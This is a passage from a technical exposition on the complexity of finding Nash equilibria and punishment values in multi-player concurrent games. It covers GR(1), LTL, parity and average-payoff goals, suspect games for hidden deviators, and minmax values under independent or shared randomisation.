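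The amount of memory player j needs depends on the number of "then" conditions in the goal. Bloem and colleagues build j's winning strategy from n memoryless strategies, one for each "then" condition, and switch to the next whenever the play reaches the current qᵣ. If the current strategy instead keeps some pᵢ false forever, j never has to switch again. In the six-state game, J has only one "then" condition, so J needs no memory to go to r and stay there.

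### What "polynomial" measures

The bounds above are polynomial in the size of the game, which includes the whole transition table. If each player has two actions, this table has 1,024 entries per state for ten players and 1,048,576 for twenty. With ten players, the sequentialisation creates 512 intermediate states for each original state, one for each joint action of the nine punishers, and j has two replies in each.

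If the input is the table itself, computing the punishing region takes little more time than reading the table and making a few passes over it. But designers rarely write out such a table. They more often write a short program for each player or a list of rules for when variables change. The resulting table can be exponentially larger than this description, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the table can take time exponential in the length of the description.

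Encoding the goals can similarly enlarge the graph. To express "a grant eventually follows every request" in GR(1) form, we added a label that records whether a request is pending. With ten kinds of request, each with its own label, the graph can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of each state. Bloem and colleagues note the same growth when designers supply an automaton for each requirement, because the state space is the product of all the automata.

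Their symbolic approach addresses this problem by storing a set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compressed representation of a true-or-false function, and applying Force or Reply to the whole set at once. For systems with a regular structure, the diagrams can be far smaller than a list of the states. Bloem and colleagues used the approach to build an arbiter, the component that decides which device may send data next, for an industrial bus. The number of symbolic steps is still quadratic in the number of states in the worst case, and a single step takes a lot of computation when the diagrams are large.

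In a game with several players, the program repeats the calculation for each player, because each faces a different coalition and has a different goal. This only multiplies the running time by the number of players.

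## Richer goals: full temporal logic, parity conditions and average payoffs

A GR(1) goal needs only two counters and the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so we can compute its punishing region in polynomial time. Other goals need more. Suppose K has to visit p infinitely often and q only finitely often in the six-state game, which in LTL is GF p ∧ FG ¬q. This goal falls outside GR(1), but we can still express it by giving q the number 3, p the number 2, and c, d, e and r the number 1. K wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even, and loses if it is odd. That number is 3 if the play keeps returning to q, 2 if it keeps returning to p but not to q, and 1 if it eventually stays away from both. K can win from c, d, p and q by always going from c to p and from d to c. From e and r, J can make the play stay in r from some point on. So Pun_K is {e, r}, as it was for GF p.

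### Running an automaton beside the game

For many LTL goals, numbers on the game's states are not enough, because the outcome depends on what happened earlier. A deterministic parity automaton can supply the missing memory. It is a finite machine that reads the labels of the play step by step, and its current internal state and the label it reads determine its next internal state. Each internal state carries a number, and a play satisfies the formula exactly when the highest number that comes up infinitely often is even.

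A machine with two internal states, "clear" and "pending", can track the requirement that a grant eventually follows every request, G(request → F grant). A request without a grant moves the machine to "pending", and a grant moves it back to "clear". We number "clear" 2 and "pending" 1, so the highest recurring number is even exactly when no request waits forever. These two states are the label that we added by hand to put the requirement into GR(1) form.

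*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* notes that every LTL formula has a deterministic parity automaton. To find the punishing region for an LTL goal γⱼ, a program can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Translate γⱼ into a deterministic parity automaton.
2. Build a larger graph whose states are pairs (s, x) of a game state s and an internal state x of the automaton. The number of a pair is the number of x.
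3. Let the coalition against j move before j in every round, as for GR(1) goals.
4. Solve the resulting parity game. The pairs from which the coalition wins are the punishing ones.

A game state can be punishing when paired with one internal state but not with another, as with the two copies of e for the goal F p. The goal is prefix-independent on the larger graph of these pairs, so the theorem on equilibria applies there.

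### Where the double exponential comes from

The usual translation from a formula to an automaton has two stages. The first builds a nondeterministic automaton, in which several next states may be possible. Each internal state is a guess at which parts of the formula are true at the current step of the play, so a formula with n parts can give up to 2ⁿ states. A play satisfies the formula if some series of guesses turns out to be right.

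In a game, a guess about the future can fail because it may depend on moves the opponent has not yet made. Suppose a game has three states u, v and w, where p holds in u and w but not in v. The opponent can stay in u or move to v, from which the play goes to w and stays there. Every play satisfies FG p. A guessing automaton for FG p has to pick a moment from which p will always hold. If it picks a moment while the play is in u, the opponent moves to v and the guess is wrong. If it waits for the play to reach w, the opponent stays in u forever and the automaton never makes its guess. The player with the goal FG p would therefore lose the game built with this automaton, even though every play of the original game satisfies the goal.

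The second stage therefore builds a deterministic automaton that tracks all the surviving guesses at once. There are 2ⁿ possible guesses, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of guesses, which gives the second exponential.

For some formulas, no cleverer translation can avoid this growth. Suppose a play lists words of k bits, each after a marker #, and then gives one more word after a single marker $. Consider the property that the last word already occurred in the list. With b for "the current bit is 1" and Xⁱ for i copies of X, the LTL formula is

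F( # ∧ ⋀ᵢ [ (Xⁱ b ∧ G($ → Xⁱ b)) ∨ (Xⁱ ¬b ∧ G($ → Xⁱ ¬b)) ] ),

where i runs from 1 to k. It holds if some word in the list agrees with the last word in every bit. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which word will come back and remember only that one. A deterministic automaton has to remember the whole set of words in the list. If two different sets led to the same internal state, some word would belong to one set and not to the other, and the automaton would give the same answer for both when that word came last. For k = 5, the formula has about two hundred symbols, there are 32 possible words, and the automaton needs at least 2³² internal states, or about four billion.

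### Equilibria when the goals are in LTL

The E-Nash problem with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete. For the upper bound, a program builds an automaton for each player's goal and for φ, runs them in parallel with the graph, and searches for a play as in the GR(1) case. With N players, the sizes of the automata multiply, so their exponents add up to about N·2ⁿ and their product is still doubly exponential.

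The lower bound comes from two-player games with an LTL goal, which are 2EXPTIME-complete to solve. Suppose player A wants ψ and player B wants ¬ψ, and ask whether some equilibrium satisfies ψ. If A has a winning strategy, A can play it while B plays anything, and the result is an equilibrium that satisfies ψ because B cannot gain by deviating. Conversely, if an equilibrium satisfies ψ, then B loses and has no profitable deviation, so A's strategy defeats every strategy of B. The answer to E-Nash is therefore "yes" exactly when A can force ψ, which makes E-Nash at least as hard as solving the two-player game. According to Gutierrez and colleagues, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete even when the input lists the game state by state, so the difficulty does not come from a compressed description of the graph.

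### How hard parity games are

The program must then solve a parity game on the larger graph. The classical algorithm for three numbers extends to d numbers by nesting more loops, and takes on the order of E·V^(d−1) steps on a graph with V states and E edges. This is polynomial for any fixed d, but not if d can grow with the graph.

Deciding which side wins a parity game from a given state is in both NP and coNP. The winning side has a winning strategy that depends only on the current state. Such a strategy is short, and a program can quickly check whether the opponent can beat it, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short evidence. Problems with this property are rarely complete for NP, and many researchers expected a polynomial algorithm for parity games.

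In 2017, Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games. With V states and d different numbers, it takes on the order of V^(log₂ d + 6) steps, so the exponent grows only with the logarithm of d. With 64 different numbers the exponent is 12, compared with more than 60 for the classical method. The algorithm keeps a record of the play, roughly log V · log d bits long, that is enough to recognise a loop that one side wins. Adding this record to the states turns the parity game into a game where one side only has to reach a target.

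In an average-payoff game, every state carries a weight, and one player, Max, tries to maximize the long-run average weight while the other, Min, tries to minimize it. According to *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026), Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan asked in 1988 whether these games have a polynomial-time algorithm.

### From parity to average payoffs

A simple translation turns every parity game into an average-payoff game. On a graph with n states, a state with the number p gets the weight (−n)ᵖ. Even numbers get positive weights and odd numbers negative ones, and each step up multiplies the size by n. In the six-state game with K's goal GF p ∧ FG ¬q, this gives:

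| State | c | d | p | q | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weight** | −6 | −6 | 36 | −216 | −6 | −6 |
| **Best average K can secure** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −6 | −6 |

From c, K goes to p every time. J's best reply is to take the detour through d, giving the loop c p d with average (−6 + 36 − 6)/3 = 8. From e and r, J settles in r, so K averages −6. The values are negative exactly at the states in Pun_K.

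To see why this works in general, take a loop that visits no state twice, and let d be the highest number on it. At least one state contributes (−n)ᵈ. At most n − 1 other states have lower numbers, and together they contribute at most (n − 1)·nᵈ⁻¹ in absolute value, which is less than nᵈ. So the total is positive if d is even and negative if d is odd.

The rest follows from a classical theorem that both players in an average-payoff game have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Suppose Max can secure a positive average from s, and fix such a strategy. Every loop that Min can bring about has a positive total, because Min could otherwise repeat it forever and keep the average from being positive. If the highest number that recurs infinitely often on some play were odd, the recurring states would contain a loop with that number as its highest. That loop would have a negative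 total, which is impossible, so Max wins the parity game from s. If the value is negative, the same argument shows that Min wins. The value cannot be 0, because no loop without repeated states has total 0.

The weights are large but short to write down, since nᵖ has about p·log₁₀ n digits. The value iteration of Zwick and Paterson takes time polynomial in the magnitude of the weights, which helps when they are small. But a parity game with 100 states and numbers up to 10 has weights up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, so a useful algorithm has to take time at most polynomial in the number of digits.

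Nobody has found a polynomial-time translation from average-payoff games to parity games. Gutierrez and colleagues cited one in 2022 to argue that average-payoff games have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, but the known translation goes from parity games to average-payoff games.

### The polynomial algorithm of 2026

Average-payoff games got quasi-polynomial algorithms in October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists such algorithms for average-payoff games, parity games and stochastic games, in which chance also moves. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) solves all three through a single problem, finding a fixed point of an ℓ∞ contraction. In the same month, Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, still called the existence of a polynomial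 algorithm a major open problem. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) proved a polynomial bound for inputs with a little random noise added. Noise does not help with parity goals, because noise that is small next to the largest weight can be much larger than the smallest ones.

A month later, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) solved the problem in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. On a graph of size N with k states where chance moves, their algorithm takes N to the power O(2ᵏ) operations. Without chance, k is 0 and the bound is polynomial. The algorithm is also strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the graph and not on how many digits the weights have. A crucial step comes from an OpenAI manuscript of the same month, which gave the first strongly polynomial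 algorithm for linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Older methods may need more operations when the input numbers are longer, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

Roughly, when there are no chance moves, the algorithm replaces the average by a discounted sum whose discount factor β is so close to 1 that strategies that are optimal for the sum are also optimal for the average. Earlier bounds for methods that improve strategies step by step grow with 1/(1 − β), which may be extremely large here, so Lu and colleagues needed a method whose running time does not depend on β.

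The method keeps one strategy for Max and one for Min. With Max's strategy fixed, only Min has choices left, and computing Min's best reply is easy. This gives L(s), the payoff that Max's strategy guarantees from state s. Fixing Min's strategy instead gives U(s), the most that Max can get against it. The true value lies between L(s) and U(s). If the two are equal in every state, both strategies are optimal.

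Otherwise, let W be the largest gap between U and L. The algorithm takes the midpoint y of the two as its estimate and looks for a correction u(s) in every state, between −W/4 and W/4, that satisfies

u(s) = best over moves s → t of [ w(s) + β·y(t) − y(s) + u(t) ], cut off at ±W/4,

where w(s) is the weight of s and "best" means the maximum where Max moves and the minimum where Min moves. The moves that attain the best value replace a player's old moves wherever they improve on the old guarantee. The new gap is then at most W/2.

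Finding the corrections is the hard part, and Lu and colleagues do it with the construction from OpenAI's manuscript. Applying the right side of the equation to any trial list of corrections gives a new list, and comparing the two gives a direction, up or down, for each state. After a slight adjustment of the equation, this direction is certain to be right in the state where the trial is furthest from the solution. It may be wrong in the other states, and it is not known which state is furthest. The construction works despite this by keeping a weighted pool of guesses about the solution, using the weights to choose each trial, and shifting weight towards the guesses that the directions support. After polynomially many trials it has a good approximation, from which linear programming recovers an exact solution.

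The gap reaches 0 after polynomially many rounds, however large the weights are. Halving alone would give a bound that grows with the weights, since a gap of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ needs a thousand halvings to reach 1. But every gap is a difference between the payoffs of two pairs of strategies, and therefore a combination, with small whole-number coefficients, of a fixed list of polynomially many numbers. Lu and colleagues prove that the positive values of such combinations fall into clusters, at most one for each number in the list. The gap can halve only polynomially many times within a cluster before it must drop to a lower cluster or to 0.

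With the weights (−n)ᵖ, the same algorithm solves parity games, so the punishing region for a parity goal can also be computed in polynomial time, however many priorities the game has. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information among the advances of that November. Computing punishing regions in games without chance moves does not require this more general result.

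Punishers need a strategy as well as a region. Dorfman and Zwick show that in average-payoff games, finding optimal strategies from a list of all the values is as hard as solving the game from the start. The table above shows why the values are not enough. At c, K can move to p or q, which both have the value 8, but if K always goes to q, the play repeats c q forever and averages −111. Lu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by returning optimal strategies together with the values.

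### Punishment values

Average payoffs can also be goals in their own right, for example when a component should use little energy per step. Each player i has a weight wᵢ(s) in every state s, and the player's payoff is the long-run average of these weights along the play. If the averages keep fluctuating, the payoff is their limit inferior, the lowest level to which they keep returning. If the play eventually repeats a loop, the payoff is the average over that loop.

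With average payoffs, players no longer simply win or lose, so the punishment value punᵢ(s) replaces the punishing region. It is the highest average that player i can reach from s when all the others play against i. As before, the others fix their strategies first, so a program can compute the value by solving an average-payoff game in which the coalition moves first in every round. The intermediate state after the coalition's move gets the weight of the state before it, so every weight occurs twice in a row and the average does not change.

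Suppose a game has three states, a, b and h. In state a, player i has weight 1 and can stay or move to b. In state b, player i has weight 0, and player K can stay or move to h. In state h, player i has weight 5, and the play stays there forever. All of K's weights are 0. Then punᵢ(a) = 1, since i can stay in a and K would answer a move to b by staying in b. The other values are punᵢ(b) = 0 and punᵢ(h) = 5.

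From a, player i can always get 1 by staying, so no equilibrium gives i less. In equilibrium, either i stays in a forever and gets 1, which is stable because K threatens to stay in b, or the play goes through b to h and i gets 5. A play that goes to b and stays there is not an equilibrium, because i would rather have stayed in a.

### Which plays are equilibria

For GR(1) goals, every move on an equilibrium play has to be punishing-secure for every loser. Gutierrez and colleagues replace this with a condition that has a threshold. For a number z, a move (s, a) is z-secure for player i if

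punᵢ(tr(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′))) ≤ z for every action aᵢ′ of player i.

So if player i deviates from a z-secure move, the others can hold i to an average of at most z. Their theorem then states that an eventually repeating play π is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when there is a threshold zᵢ for each player i, chosen from i's punishment values, such that

- every move on π is zᵢ-secure for i, and
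- zᵢ ≤ payᵢ(π).

**From an equilibrium to thresholds.** Suppose π is the outcome of an equilibrium. Let zᵢ be the highest punishment value among the states that player i can reach with a single action in some round of π while the others play their agreed actions. This maximum exists because the game has finitely many states, and every move on π is zᵢ-secure by definition. Now suppose payᵢ(π) < zᵢ. In some round, i has an action that leads to a state t with punᵢ(t) = zᵢ. Player i can follow π up to that round, move to t, and then play a best reply to the others' fixed strategies, which earns at least punᵢ(t) whatever those strategies are. The rounds before t do not affect the long-run average, so i's payoff is at least zᵢ > payᵢ(π), which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

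**From thresholds to an equilibrium.** Suppose suitable thresholds exist. The players agree to follow π, and if some player j deviates, all the others switch to a strategy that holds j to the punishment value of the current state. The move from which j deviated was zⱼ-secure, so the play is now in a state t with punⱼ(t) ≤ zⱼ. From then on j averages at most punⱼ(t), and

punⱼ(t) ≤ zⱼ ≤ payⱼ(π).

So the deviation does not pay.

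The trigger machine's alarm must now be able to name any player, since any of them might deviate in the hope of a higher average. But the machine no longer needs a counter during the punishment, because in average-payoff games the punishers' choices need to depend only on the current state.

The theorem for GR(1) goals has the same form, with payoffs of 0 and 1. A winner's threshold can be 1, which makes every move secure. A loser's threshold must be 0, which makes "z-secure" the same as "punishing-secure".

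### The search and a reversed inequality

As before, the theorem turns E-Nash into a search for a path. Gutierrez and colleagues compute all the punishment values, guess a threshold zᵢ for each player, delete the states and moves that the thresholds rule out, and look for an eventually repeating play that satisfies φ and gives every player i at least zᵢ.

Their printed procedure reverses an inequality in the third step. It deletes the states where punᵢ(s) ≤ zᵢ for some player i, although these are the states where the threat is strong enough. In the three-state game it would delete everything, since K's punishment values and threshold are all 0. The states to delete are those where punᵢ(s) > zᵢ, along with the moves that are not zᵢ-secure. With this correction, the search from a runs as follows:

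| Threshold zᵢ | States that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | The initial state a is gone. |
| 1 | a, b | Staying in a gives i the required 1. Ending up in b gives 0, which is too little. |
| 5 | a, b, h | Every play that reaches h gives i the required 5. |

Looking for a single simple loop is not enough when several players have thresholds. On the wireless channel, the loop has to alternate between a slot that favours user 1 and one that favours user 2 for both users to have a positive average. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore describe the loop by a linear program. It has a variable xₑ for each edge e, which stands for the number of times the loop uses that edge, and these constraints:

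- no xₑ is negative, and at least one edge is in use;
- the loop enters every state as often as it leaves it;
- for each player i, the sum of wᵢ(s) − zᵢ over all visits to states s is at least 0, so that i averages at least zᵢ.

A loop satisfies a GR(1) formula φ either by visiting every "then" condition at least once or by avoiding at least one "if" condition entirely. Both cases are easy to write as further constraints. The edges in use must also be connected so that one loop can run through all of them, and the program can guess this set of edges in advance.

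### What faster solvers leave unchanged

Gutierrez and colleagues give the following complexities for E-Nash:

| Players' goals | Formula φ | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of players |
| average payoffs | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| average payoffs | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The polynomial algorithm for average-payoff games changes none of these classes. For LTL goals, the running time is high because the automaton is large. An automaton for a formula of length n has on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, up to smaller factors in the exponent, and about 2ⁿ different parity numbers. The classical parity algorithm raises the number of states to the power 2ⁿ, which gives 2 to the power 2²ⁿ. This is still doubly exponential, so the classical algorithm is enough for the upper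 bound. A faster solver lowers the exponent, but the lower bound shows that doubly exponential time is unavoidable in general.

For average payoffs and an LTL formula, the lower bound comes from ordinary verification, as it does for GR(1) goals. Setting all the weights to 0 is enough here, since no player can then gain by deviating.

With a GR(1) formula φ, finding the right play can again be as hard as SAT even when the punishment values are easy to compute, as a variant of Ummels's encoding of SAT shows. In that game, player 0 names one literal from each clause in turn, and for each variable X there is a player X who can move to a sink whenever player 0 names "not X". Give player X the weight −1 wherever player 0 names "X" and 0 everywhere else, and let φ require that the play return to the first clause infinitely often. If player 0 keeps naming both "X" and "not X", player X has a negative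 average and would rather move to the sink, where the average is 0. The rest of Ummels's argument carries over.

With the new algorithm, the whole search takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players. Computing the punishment values was previously the only step without a polynomial algorithm. Each player has at most as many possible thresholds as the game has states, so a program can try all combinations in polynomial time. For each combination, it can find a suitable loop for a GR(1) formula by repeatedly solving linear programs and splitting the graph whenever a solution falls into unconnected parts.

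## When punishers cannot act as one: hidden deviators and independent randomisation

The definition of a punishing state treats the coalition against j as a single opponent that knows j is the player to punish and chooses all its members' actions together. Actual punishers may see that someone has deviated without seeing who it was, and if they randomise their actions, they may have to do so independently of one another.

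### A deviation that either of two players could have made

The trigger machine reads every player's action. Bouyer and colleagues instead let strategies depend only on the states the play has visited, because players in a distributed system often see only the effects of an action. Players then notice a deviation only when the play reaches an unexpected state.

Consider a game with players 1, 2 and K and four states:

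- In s, players 1 and 2 each choose, at the same moment, to stay or to leave. If both stay, the play remains in s. Otherwise it moves to x.
- In x, player K moves to u or to v, and the play stays there forever.

Player 1 wants GF u, player 2 wants GF v, and K wants GF s. Suppose the players agree that 1 and 2 always stay, so K wins and the other two lose. State x is punishing for player 1 because K can go to v, and for player 2 because K can go to u. Every move on the agreed play is therefore punishing-secure for both losers. If the players see one another's actions, the agreed play is the outcome of an equilibrium in which K goes to v if player 1 left and to u if player 2 left.

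If K sees only states, K's strategy must fix a single answer for when the play moves to x after, say, five rounds in s. Player 1 gains by leaving in that round if the answer is u, and player 2 gains if it is v. The agreed play is therefore no longer the outcome of any equilibrium, and K loses in every equilibrium because K can win only if the play stays in s forever.

Players can deter a deviator they cannot identify if one response punishes everyone who might have deviated. If three users share the wireless channel and cannot tell who spoiled a slot, all three can emit in every slot from then on. No single user can then get a message through, so the deviator is punished, whoever it was.

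### The suspect game

To decide in general whether such a response exists, Bouyer and colleagues turn the game into a turn-based game for two players, Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that a play π is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, and Adam tries to find a profitable deviation. A position consists of a state s and a set P of suspects, which at first contains all the players. Each round has three steps:

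1. Eve proposes a joint action a for the state s.
2. Adam picks the next state t. If t is the state to which a leads, Adam obeys Eve.
3. A player i in P remains a suspect if i alone could have brought the play to t, which means that tr(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′)) = t for some action aᵢ′.

When Adam obeys, all the suspects remain, because each of them could have brought the play to t by following the proposal. When Adam picks another state, the players who could not have caused the move stop being suspects. The set of suspects never grows, so it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if every player who remains a suspect forever and loses on π also loses on the play that Eve and Adam produce. If no suspects remain, Eve wins, because no single player's deviation could have produced that play.

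For prefix-independent goals, π is the outcome of an equilibrium exactly when Eve can propose the moves of π in turn, with Adam obeying, and always stay in her winning region. A winning strategy for Eve responds to every sequence of states that a deviation could produce. Because Eve knows the set of suspects but not which of them deviated, each response has to work against all of them.

In the example, Eve proposes that players 1 and 2 stay, and Adam moves the play to x. K has no choice in s, so the suspects are now 1 and 2. Whether Eve proposes u or v, Adam obeys and one of the two suspects wins, so Eve loses.

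In a variant of this game, K has a third option in x, a move to a new state y. In y, player 1 can go to z, where the play stays forever, or to r, where K again chooses between u and v. Eve can now propose that K go to y and that player 1 then go to z, where both suspects lose. If Adam moves the play to r instead, only player 1 could have caused this, so player 2 is no longer a suspect and Eve proposes v. Staying in s forever is therefore again an equilibrium outcome. K can move to u or v from both x and r, but these moves are enough to punish the deviator only in r, where a single suspect remains.

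In a turn-based game, every unexpected move has exactly one suspect, the player whose turn it was. Hiding the actions then makes no difference.

### What tracking suspects costs

Bouyer and colleagues show that the number of reachable positions in the suspect game is polynomial in the size of the transition table, provided that the input lists the whole table, even though N players have 2ᴺ possible sets of suspects. Every player who could have caused an unexpected move has at least two actions in the state where the move occurred. If ten players are under suspicion, the table therefore has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries for that state alone, as many as there are subsets of the ten.

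The following table gives the complexity of deciding whether a concurrent game has an equilibrium with given winners and losers:

| Each player's goal | Complexity |
|---|---|
| GF p | complete for polynomial time |
| F p, G p or FG p | NP-complete |
| parity | complete for polynomial time with one batch of questions to an NP solver |
| any Boolean condition on the states that recur forever, given as a circuit | PSPACE-complete |

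Ummels had already found a polynomial algorithm for GF p and proved NP-hardness for FG p in turn-based games, so neither simultaneous moves nor hidden actions raise the complexity class for these two goals. However, if the input describes the transitions by a list of rules instead of a table, the problem is PSPACE-hard even for reachability, safety and GF p goals.

For GR(1) goals, the states include if-counters and then-counters. Eve needs the if-counter of each remaining losing suspect to return to 0 infinitely often, and their then-counters to be at 0 only finitely often. Adam wins if some then-counter returns to 0 infinitely often whenever all these if-counters do. This is again a GR(1) condition, with a single "then" part, so the suspect game can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

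### Noisy signals in repeated games

Economists study a related problem called imperfect public monitoring. Nobody sees the others' actions, but everyone sees a signal whose probabilities depend on those actions. Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma see only whether a joint project goes well or badly. It goes badly with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and with probability 0.5 if one of them defects. The players cannot tell from a bad result whether someone defected, so to deter defection they have to punish bad results even when nobody has deviated.

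Let v be the average payoff of each player under the agreement, and suppose that after a bad result each player's payoff from then on falls by D. A player who defects gains 1 in that round and makes the punishment more likely by 0.4. With the discount factor δ, defecting does not pay if

(1 − δ) · 1 ≤ δ · 0.4 · D, or δD/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.5.

The punishment also follows one tenth of the rounds in which both cooperate, so

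v = (1 − δ) · 1 + δ(v − 0.1 · D), or v = 1 − 0.1 · δD/(1 − δ).

Together these give v ≤ 0.75. Each player loses at least a quarter of the cooperative payoff, however patient they are.

The loss comes from punishing both players for what only one of them might have done. Suppose instead that the project can fail in two ways, and failure of type i has probability 0.1 if player i cooperates and 0.5 if player i defects. After a failure of type 1, the players can shift an amount D of future payoff from player 1 to player 2, and after a failure of type 2 they can do the reverse. If both cooperate, these shifts cancel on average. A player who defects still loses 0.4 · D in expectation.

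Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin built a folk theorem on this idea in 1994. It requires that each player's deviations change the signal's probabilities, and that different players' deviations change them in different ways. Sufficiently patient players can then come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than the minmax value, as long as the set of such payoffs isn't flat (in a two-player game, for instance, it must be more than a line). In the example, both can get close to 1. The condition on the signal plays the same role as the sets in the suspect game, but it compares probabilities instead of listing who could have caused a particular move.

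### When the punishers see different things

In the suspect game, all players see the same states and can therefore keep the same list of suspects. If different players see different parts of the state, E-Nash becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Gutierrez and colleagues note that this holds whether the input lists the states one by one or describes them in compressed form.

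The difficulty arises even when two punishers, A and B, have to defeat a known opponent J. The usual argument, which goes back to Gary Peterson and John Reif in 1979, encodes a computation in such a game. J can ask A or B to spell out, symbol by symbol, the next configuration of a computer, meaning a complete description of its memory at one step of a run. Neither A nor B sees how often J has asked the other.

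J can ask A and B for the same step, to check that their answers agree, or ask B for the step after A's, to check that B's answer correctly follows from A's. The game can compare the answers one symbol at a time with only finitely many states. Because A and B cannot tell which check J is making, the only safe strategy for each is to recite the true run from the beginning.

Now let A and B win if they pass every check and, when J keeps asking, eventually describe a configuration in which the computer has halted. They have a winning strategy exactly when the computer halts, and in that case finite machines that store the run are enough. No algorithm can therefore always decide whether A and B can punish J, because it would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

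### Separate coins and a shared coin

Even when everybody knows whom to punish, the punishers may find it hard to choose their actions together. In the following one-round game, A and B each pick a bit, and J picks a or b without seeing the bits. J's payoffs are:

| | Both bits are 0 | Both bits are 1 | The bits differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **J picks a** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **J picks b** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

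A and B want to keep J's payoff low. How low they can keep it depends on how they can choose their bits:

**Fixed choices: 1.** Whatever bits A and B fix, J can work them out and has an action that pays 1 against them.

If A and B randomise independently, they can hold J to 3/4 but no lower. Let A pick 0 with probability p and B pick 0 with probability q. Then a fails with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and b fails with probability pq. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16 because p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4. So at least one of the two actions fails with probability at most 1/4, and J gets at least 3/4 by picking it. If A and B each toss a fair coin, both actions fail with probability 1/4, so J gets exactly 3/4.

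If A and B see the same fair coin, hidden from J, they can both pick 0 on heads and both pick 1 on tails. J's average payoff is then 1/2 whether J chooses a or b. A and B cannot do better, because J can choose between a and b by tossing a separate fair coin, which gives an average payoff of 1/2 if A's and B's bits agree and 1 if they differ.

This game appears as one case of a proof in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008). The folk theorem's minmax value assumes that the punishers randomise independently, so here it is 3/4. In a two-player game, the lowest payoff to which the punisher can hold the other player equals the highest payoff that player can guarantee by randomising. With two or more punishers, these values can differ, and here J can guarantee only 1/2.

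In the repeated game, this difference can determine whether J keeps to an agreement. Suppose the agreement gives J an average of 0.6. If A and B punish with separate coins, J would rather deviate and earn 0.75 from then on. A shared coin would leave J with only 0.5 after deviating, so J keeps to the agreement. A and B have to hide the shared coin from J, who could otherwise pick a on heads and b on tails and earn 1 in every round.

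When punishers randomise independently, their optimal probabilities and the minmax value can also be irrational, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. Hansen and colleagues describe a game in which J can bet that both bits are 0, that A's bit is 1, or that B's bit is 1, and gets 1 for a correct bet. If A and B each pick 0 with probability p, the three bets win with probabilities p², 1 − p and 1 − p. A and B minimise J's best chance of winning by making these equal, so p² = 1 − p. This gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and a minmax value of about 0.382. With a shared coin, A and B could use the bit pairs 00, 01 and 10 with probability 1/3 each and hold J to 1/3.

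### How hard it is to find the worst punishment

In a two-player game, the punisher has nobody to coordinate with, so the minmax value can be found by solving a two-player zero-sum game with linear programming. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to find, in polynomial time, a Nash equilibrium of any repeated two-player game with average payoffs. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a single round seems to be harder, since that problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that solves all of them.

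Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, showed that the advantage of repetition disappears with a third player. They first prove that in a three-player game with n actions each and payoffs of 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to compute the minmax value to within 3/n². The proof encodes the problem of colouring the nodes of a graph with three colours so that no two neighbours have the same colour. A and B each name a node and a colour. J names one of the two players and guesses that player's node. J gets 1 in any of three cases:

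- The guess is right.
- A and B gave different colours to the same node.
- A and B gave the same colour to two neighbouring nodes.

If the graph's n nodes have a valid colouring, A and B can both learn it in advance and each pick a random node together with its colour. They then never contradict each other, and J guesses right with probability 1/n. If no valid colouring exists, their separate choices sometimes clash, and J gets at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing J's minmax value precisely enough therefore shows whether the graph has a valid colouring.

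The hardness depends on A and B randomising independently. If they shared a coin, they could always name the same random node and colour it red. They would never clash, and J would get exactly 1/n on every graph, so the value would contain no information about colourings.

If A and B flip separate coins with probabilities x and y, J's expected payoffs contain products such as x · y. If they share a coin, each pair of actions has a single probability z, and the payoffs are sums of these probabilities with fixed weights. A linear program can minimise such sums but not the products. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), deciding whether a three-player minmax value is at most 0 is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem at least as hard as any in NP.

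Hansen and colleagues show that approximating the value even to within 1/nᵉ is NP-hard for any fixed e > 0. For a fixed error such as 0.01, they give an algorithm that runs in time n^O(log n). If the number of J's actions is fixed, a program can approximate the value to many digits in polynomial time.

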